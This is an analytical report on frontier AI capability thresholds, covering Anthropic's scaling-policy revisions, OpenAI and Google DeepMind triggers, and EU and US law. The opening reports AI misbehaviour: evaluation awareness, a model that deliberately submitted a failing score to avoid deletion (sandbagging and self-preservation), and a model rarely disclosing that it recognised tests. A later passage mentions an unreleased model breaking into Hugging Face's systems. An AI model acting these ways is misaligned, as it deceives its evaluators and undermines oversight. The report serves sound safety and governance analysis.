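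A model's ability to recognise a test affects behaviour tests more directly than ability tests. A behaviour test measures how a model behaves, for example whether it deceives a user, so a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can pass without being safe. An ability test measures what a model can do, and a model can't solve a hard problem just by recognising the test. Recognition mainly threatens an ability score if the model then fails on purpose. The score would be too low, as with a small token budget, but raising the budget would not reliably fix it, because a model can fail on purpose with any number of tokens.

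Evidence that models strategically underperform without being told to is limited. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models can sometimes do so when instructed, but found no evidence that they attempt it spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a case that comes closer. A model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

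Testers can't count on a model to disclose when it recognizes an evaluation. IAPS reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

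## Anthropic's threshold decisions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The company also publishes many of its test results and its reasons for each change, so outsiders can follow its triggers through several rounds of measurement.

### The sixfold buffer

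The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to pause training if a model was about to reach the next level before that level's protections were ready.

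Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It measured this margin in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that would produce an equally capable model if training methods had not improved. The tests were meant to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute a model would need to become dangerous. Anthropic planned to repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning.

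Suppose the tests trigger at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger starts at 6. In the worst case, a model is just below 1 at one test and just below 4 at the next, which leaves a margin of only a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. That margin had to cover any training during the tests and any ability the testers had failed to draw out. Most of the post-training techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. If someone discovered such a technique just after a test, a model at 1 would move to about 5, barely below the danger level, and a model at 4 would move to 20.

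Anthropic made some allowance for this. It counted a model as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% of the training budget would give it the dangerous abilities. In the autonomy test, a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and the test triggered when it had passed half the tasks. A model that succeeds only 10% of the time would pass such a task with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

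Under the policy, Anthropic would also replace a test that proved too strict and update the policy before it resumed training. If a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

### What Anthropic could not measure

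In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully carried out this plan. It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and its methods could not confidently predict the buffer's size. It had used observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that the risk from these lapses was minimal.

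Both problems affect the same buffer, because weak elicitation uses up some of it and Anthropic did not know how large it was.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published that month, dropped the sixfold figure. Testers now had to match the effort they expected from real attackers and estimate informally how further progress would change the results. Anthropic also stopped specifying tests in advance. To release a model under ASL-2, staff had to argue that its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This put the burden of proof on the company but also let it decide what distance was sufficient.

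Commenters on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* disagreed about how much the change mattered. One objected that the chief executive, who would approve the decision, had a strong incentive to release models. Another replied that the old policy had not specified any test in full detail either.

Anthropic also changed the autonomy trigger to a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that the abilities described in the trigger did not require ASL-3.

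### ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

The ASL-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use them. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, it judged that the model was far enough below this threshold to be released under ASL-2, but thought there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3.

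Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after the Sonnet 3.7 launch, the company decided to protect its next top model at Level 3 even if testing had not yet shown this to be necessary. The company wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to need practice in running them.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The ASL-3 protections included classifiers, which are AI models that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 passed the threshold requiring these protections, and said it might remove them if further testing showed that it did not.

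### The bioweapons acquisition trial

The main experiment behind the decision measured uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model's help than without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

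| Group | Average score | Uplift over control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's analysis suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. Writing a plan is also a much weaker test than making a weapon, which takes materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

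This trial could not have reached the upper line, because the control score was 25% and even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. This may refer to the 80% average score that it had chosen in advance as a sign of ASL-3 ability in the Sonnet 3.7 trial.

The uplift figure of 2.53 is very uncertain. For a ratio of two averages,

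$$\text{relative error} \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{s_{\text{assisted}}}{63}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_{\text{control}}}{25}\right)^2}$$

where each $s$ is the standard error of that group's average. Anthropic does not define the ± figures beside the results, so the table shows three possible meanings. If they are standard deviations between participants, and each group had nine people, each standard error for Opus 4 is 13/√9, or 4.3 points, and the relative error is about 19%.

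| Meaning of the ± figures | 95% range for Opus 4 | 95% range for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between participants | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin on the group average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error of the group average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

These are rough figures, calculated on a logarithmic scale. The Opus 4 range includes 2.8 in every row. Even in the narrowest case, someone with no other information would put the chance that the true uplift was above 2.8 at roughly 30%. With the same averages, Anthropic would have needed about 80 people in each group to show with 95% confidence that the uplift was below 2.8.

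Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group's score, because it is small and the calculation divides by it. If the control group had averaged 22% rather than 25%, the uplift for Opus 4 would have been 2.86.

The measured uplift also depended on the grading rubric. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Sonnet 3.7, but the figure fell by about 27%, to 1.53, when Deloitte updated its rubric. If the new rubric lowered every ratio in the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5 under the old one, well above 2.8. The lines came from an analysis of real-world uplift, so neither rubric is obviously the right one to compare with them.

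### The rule-out standard in practice

Anthropic distinguishes rule-in tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold, from rule-out tests, which are meant to show that it has not. Under a rule-out standard, safeguards apply unless the evidence shows that the model is below the threshold. The trial did not show that Opus 4 was dangerous, so a rule that required proof of danger would have left it at ASL-2. Anthropic found the result close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them.

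Other evidence supported the same conclusion. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Outside experts who questioned the model reported substantially increased risk in parts of the weapons process, although the model still made critical errors. Anthropic also gave its decision-makers the scores from every version of the model it had tested during training, so they would see a strong earlier result even if the final version scored lower.

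Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, above the rule-out line on both. Anthropic noted that the model was below the rule-in line and kept it at ASL-2, relying on the experts' reports and the uplift trial. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, so the measured uplift of 1.70 may understate the released model's uplift. In the table above, the Sonnet 4 range stays below 2.8 only under the first meaning of the ± figures.

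A rule-out standard also becomes harder to meet as models improve. By May 2025, Anthropic no longer treated some tests as informative. On one set of virology questions, even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average of 22.1%. Once models pass every quick test, a developer can no longer use those tests to rule out dangerous capabilities, and every new model gets the safeguards by default. That is tolerable if the safeguards are manageable, as Anthropic later said ASL-3 was.

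### The AI research threshold

Anthropic had another threshold, for models that could speed up AI research, and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to make an "affirmative case" that identified the main dangers from a model with goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them.

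The early test results were clear: Sonnet 3.7 solved an average of 9.65 out of 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, or 23%, against a threshold of 50%. A year later, the tests were much less useful. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

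According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had saturated most of the autonomy tests, scoring too high for the tests to show whether they had reached the threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, which METR found did not adequately support the conclusion. The staff knew the work better than any outsider, but the sample was small, and their employer would have faced new obligations if they had said the threshold was reached.

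Anthropic had partly prepared for this problem. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced that the model was below the threshold. Like the neutral capital buffer for banks, this measure doesn't depend on a signal, so a wrong finding does less harm. Unlike a buffer, though, a report only describes the risk and can't absorb losses.

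### Version 3.0 and the "zone of ambiguity"

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the announcement that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

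Anthropic had supported a better experiment, a large trial in a real laboratory, but it did not settle the matter. The results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. An economist can wait years for a better estimate of the 1975 output gap and still learn something about 1975, but a developer that waits a year for a better estimate of one model's capabilities has to make decisions about its successors in the meantime.

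Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The policy still has thresholds, but Anthropic no longer tries to specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed them.

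The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed more. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. It still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could keep foreign governments from stealing a model's weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will delay its own work to meet the recommendations if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model. It also promises to delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them.

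Version 3.0 also merged the two AI research thresholds into one at the higher level, defined as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. The new version dropped AI R&D-4, the threshold Anthropic had struggled to rule out for Opus 4.6 two weeks earlier, along with the obligation to make an affirmative case.

Risk reports can also change after publication. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of the automated research section of Anthropic's first risk report. The reviews covered the text METR had originally received and the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

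### Moving the lines

Anthropic has since rewritten its thresholds several times. In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities overall, and not to how much researchers produce. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives an example. If computing power and better methods each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

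$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

Version 3.4 also addressed the case where AI tools greatly speed up research while other sources of progress slow down. If the overall rate of progress stays constant, the model has not crossed the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without it. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect accelerating progress, and a steady trend may continue. A model can also cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

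The doubling test depends on a growth rate, so Anthropic has to decide whether progress has really sped up and whether AI caused the change, rather than place a single model on an ability scale. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, progress since 2023 looked 26% faster, though the models were the same. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a well-resourced team. Now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that the team could do without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon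 filters off*, the company accepted in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models might give such teams significant help, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same models might have met it.

### Decisions since the summer of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons, according to gentic.news. Anthropic applied protections for both.

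In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release, but it was not slowing development broadly.

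Anthropic judged that its models had still not crossed the AI research threshold, but with less confidence because its tests were saturating. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a large majority of the code for the company's products and systems. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe AI had doubled its pace.

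The company again concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not reached the novel-weapons threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* finds that this conclusion depends mostly on work with human experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for this threshold more recent than May. The company now relies mostly on human judgement for novel weapons, as it did for AI research in February.

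### Precaution, retreat or honesty about weak tests

The ASL-3 decision is arguably the best example of precaution that worked. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, and it found the protections feasible at a reasonable cost. Its finding on Mythos 5 doesn't establish that Opus 4 had crossed the same threshold a year earlier, since they are different models. But a company that waited for a positive finding would have had to build the protections after it needed them.

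Anthropic's decision used the right trigger, but the company had trouble carrying it out. The Next Web reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026.

Critics say Anthropic loosened its commitments as they began to constrain it, and the timing gives that view some support. Days before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only some. It explained that misuse was more likely to come from people getting round the safeguards than from employees stealing the model. It removed the AI R&D-4 threshold just as it became hard to rule out that a model had crossed it, and raised the novel-weapons threshold when its models might have been giving significant help. Each of these changes has a plausible reason, but all of them made it easier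 for Anthropic to continue. Some other changes, such as letting its oversight body request an outside review, made the policy stricter.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that version 3.0 broke promises on which people had based important decisions. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment and inviting outsiders to hold the company to it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. In his own account, Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself.

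Weak measurement explains why Anthropic gave up the sixfold buffer, which it had no way to check, but not why it gave up the pause. A developer that trusts its tests less has more reason to apply safeguards by default, as Anthropic did in 2025. By 2026, however, the next level required more demanding safeguards. Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation, for the view that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. The old policy required Anthropic to apply a threshold's safeguards unless it could rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Because its tests were saturated, it might soon have been unable to do either, and the policy then implied a pause. Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that less careful developers would take the lead.

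Williams and Freund were negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They worry that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could be very costly. They prefer an open admission of limits to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept.

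A company that no longer has to pause may well report its results more honestly, but outsiders need a way to check. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that the August report several times concedes his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. The policy requires outside review only if the oversight body asks for it, or if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report omits important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

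## Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and in law

In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. OpenAI still sets some of its threshold scores in advance, but its staff decide what the results mean.

### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at High could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI needs safeguards while still developing it.

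OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance, a score that suggests a model may have reached the High or Critical capability level. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below that level. If any score does, the group can find that the model has reached the level or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study. The group also considers how sound the tests were, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

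OpenAI has some rules for scores that might understate what a model can do. If a model may be failing on purpose, the framework calls for better elicitation or a conservative upper bound on the score. OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers in its biology tests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra got 38 of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge right, or 63%, against a line of 80%. Counting its 16 refusals and partial refusals as correct raises the score to 90%.

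The framework requires a new assessment when OpenAI changes a model's release conditions enough to undermine the previous assessment, for instance by publishing the weights. When elicitation methods improve, OpenAI reassesses its tests "as needed", with no fixed date.

### High without definitive evidence

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software tools, as having High capability in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. But earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together cross it. A developer that only compares each model with the previous one could miss the crossing, because each improvement might be within the test's margin of error.

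The test results were mixed. On ten hard questions that required searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. The testers had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent. Experts thought the agent could do days of research in minutes, but it also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

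OpenAI also revised one of o3's older scores. It had reported that o3, with web browsing, solved 43% of a set of laboratory problems, just above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI removed more of the contamination, o3 scored below the median expert. A trigger set at the median expert's score would have fired on o3's original score but not on the corrected one. The decision on ChatGPT agent did not depend on this correction because it drew on several kinds of evidence. OpenAI used the same precautionary reasoning for GPT-5 that August.

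For cybersecurity, OpenAI used a more explicit rule. It had found that past attacks causing severe harm required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It assigned a test and a "canary threshold" to each. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model had High capability, so it applied the safeguards, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the results did not prove High capability, because the tests leave out much of what makes real targets difficult.

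Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On the consistency test, the two models scored 87% and 90%. Each made three attempts at 34 problems, or about 102 attempts, so the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{102} + \frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{102}} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

The three-point gap could easily be due to chance. If this test was decisive, OpenAI treated two models differently on evidence that could not distinguish them. GPT-5.3-Codex improved more clearly in simulated attacks, passing 12 of 15 scenarios compared with its predecessor's 8.

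Requiring a pass on all three tests makes missed triggers more likely. If each test would catch a truly dangerous model 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three would catch it only 73% of the time. The scoring of the simulated attacks makes missed triggers less likely, because one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would have a 56% chance of passing such a scenario.

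The security firm Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and its results alone would not have supported a finding of High. The model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. In three other categories it did no better than the older GPT-5.2-thinking, though the two models used different software.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tighter security and a pause in any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

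The framework's rule for Critical models is stricter. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on August 18. When OpenAI was unsure whether a model had reached High, it applied the full safeguards for that level, but when it was unsure about Critical, it applied stricter controls and a partial pause.

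OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company paused partly because another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

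Meanwhile, OpenAI measured Astra again. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, but OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, Astra had failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published one from memory. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

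In a second check, experts examined the copy of a widely used browser that Astra had broken into after 29 hours, and found that it lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Neither check weakened the case for Critical, though either could have. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests.

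On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The change from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding had taken 25 days. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra two days after the announcement.

By September, OpenAI had retired two of the three tests that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed in February, because models had saturated them. Its thresholds for Critical capability in biology are provisional. On a test of predicting how well engineered viruses assemble, the threshold is 0.600 and Astra scored 0.528. Astra also scored below the threshold on three newer tests, for which OpenAI had surveyed 14 outside experts. OpenAI concluded that the model was not Critical in biology, but it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds.

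### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk. It sets an alert threshold below each one to give warning before a model can reach the critical level between assessments. A guard band is the distance between a dangerous level and the lower measured score at which a developer must act.

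In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Like Anthropic's early buffer, the guard band had to be wider than the gap between tests, which was sixfold in this case. The current framework requires an assessment before a new model's first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Google DeepMind also assesses later versions of a model if they have improved enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable.

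After an alert, staff first assess how close the model is to the critical level, then write a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. Google DeepMind can also adjust the threshold if faster progress has made the guard band too narrow. Moving the threshold makes sense if it was in the wrong place, but the company may already know which model the change will affect.

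Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, may have reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Decoder reports that Google took precautions while it continued to evaluate the risk. Deep Think also reached the cybersecurity alert threshold. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reports that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro reached this threshold too, but not the critical level. Once successive models reach the alert threshold, it provides little further warning. The decision then depends on judging how close each model is to the critical level, which requires a more precise measurement.

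The 2026 version also added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm. A model reaches one of these if, given its abilities, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control, so the definition of the threshold includes a rule-out standard. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new levels an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

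Both companies can also relax their safeguards if a competitor offers a similarly capable model with weaker protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. A company can therefore reopen a decision even if nobody has revised the model's score.

### Training compute in the EU AI Act

The European Union chose a quantity that is much easier to measure. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common approximation is:

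$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30%, so the true figure might be above the threshold. But a 30% error is much smaller than some of the revisions to capability scores, and later elicitation cannot change how much compute a developer used in training.

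The same stability makes compute a poor guide to risk. AISI's hacking tests showed that a larger token budget can let a model do far more with no extra training. OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before. As methods improve, more models with such capabilities will fall below a fixed compute threshold, although the Commission can amend it.

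A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold mainly has to measure and manage the risk. It must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold therefore determines who has to do the harder assessment, which limits the harm when a model crosses it without posing such risks.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate the argument, and the Commission can reject it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using other criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess that designation if it has new reasons.

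The EU's code of practice deals with measurement error more directly by requiring signatories to add a safety margin to their risk tiers. The margin must account for later improvements in capability, under-elicitation, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Developers would measure that accuracy by comparing their real-time and final estimates, as economists did for the output gap. The code does not set a size for the margin, but it requires testers to elicit capabilities as well as likely misusers could, and to minimise the risk that a model deceives them.

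Under the code, signatories may have to revisit a decision when evaluation methods improve. They must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must generally send an update at least every six months.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European compute threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They choose their own capability thresholds, so each company's own rules determine how it handles unclear evidence. They must state in the framework what would prompt an update, and publish any material change within 30 days, along with their reasons.

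As amended, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. Neither law requires a developer to add a particular safeguard when a revised score crosses a threshold. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, but it still bases its decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

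### Time to measure again

Three proposals in the US Congress would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which would leave time for another measurement if the regulator can wait for the result. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, where they could repeat tests as methods improve. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so any time for retesting would depend mainly on how the regulator used its power to block a model.

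In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is long enough for many repeat tests, including OpenAI's second look at Astra, and for METR's correction of its curve-fitting error.

A 90-day wait would have been too short to catch METR's revision of o3's time horizon, which took nine months. Large laboratory trials can also take longer than that. The proposed wait applies to AI research, so it would not by itself give testers more time before a public release.

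### How the triggers compare

| Rule | What fires it | When the evidence is unclear | Whether a later revision reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preset scores prompt a judgement by staff and leadership | Has applied High safeguards; for possible Critical capability, stricter controls and a partial pause | Possible, with no fixed date for retesting |
| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold below the critical level prompts a closer assessment | Staff judge how close the model is and write a response plan | Possible; the alert threshold can also move |
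| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation by the Commission | The provider must show that its model poses no systemic risk | New reasons can reopen a designation after six months |
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers that the company defines | A safety margin of unspecified size | Yes, if it undermines the case for accepting the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Compute and revenue determine who is covered; the company sets capability thresholds | The company follows its own framework | Depends on the framework |
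| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | Depends on the framework |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Planned release of an advanced model | The government can withhold approval | Before release, if the regulator waits for new results |
| Amodei's proposed wait | A much stronger model that would help build the next one | 60 to 90 days for more testing | Only if new results arrive in time and someone can act on them |

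## Which lessons carry over from monetary policy and which do not

Central banks, bank regulators and AI developers all act on numbers that are later revised, so advice economists wrote for one might help the others. But the economists' best-known advice, to respond less strongly to a noisy number, seems to contradict what Anthropic and OpenAI did when they added safeguards because they could not rule out dangerous capabilities.

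### What the cases have in common

In all these cases, revisions have been large compared with the distance between the estimate and the threshold. The typical revision to the American credit gap was 5.36 points, and the buffer goes from zero to full over a range of only 8 points. METR's first estimate for o3 was 26 minutes below a two-hour threshold, and revision raised it by 27 minutes.

The errors also last. Orphanides and Williams found that 89 to 99% of an error in estimating a natural rate carried over to the next quarter, depending on the method. In AI, an error carries over from one model to the next as long as testers keep using the same test. Three models in a row that score below the threshold therefore provide less reassurance than three independent results would.

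Stated error ranges are often too narrow, though the parallel with monetary policy is weaker here. METR's intervals leave out errors in the task lengths. Correcting for those errors could lower the strongest models' horizons by 0 to 60%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). But the intervals are so wide that the estimate stays inside them under most reasonable changes of method.

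Much of the error comes from the method rather than the raw data, and the available checks may not show which method is right. Orphanides and Williams used six methods of estimating the natural rate of unemployment to forecast inflation a quarter ahead. The typical forecast errors were almost identical, between 1.10 and 1.14 points, but the methods' retrospective estimates of the natural rate in 1980 ranged from 6.4% to 7.9%. AI tests can likewise rank models similarly but give different levels of capability, as when Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath raised scores but left the ranking broadly similar.

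### The case for responding less

The argument for attenuation in the noisy-signal problem has four premises:

1. The decision-maker can choose any strength of response.
2. Doing too much costs the same as doing too little by the same amount, and doubling the miss quadruples the cost.
3. Measurement errors average zero and are unrelated to the true value.
4. The decision-maker knows roughly what value to expect before taking the reading.

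If all four hold, a partial response is best.

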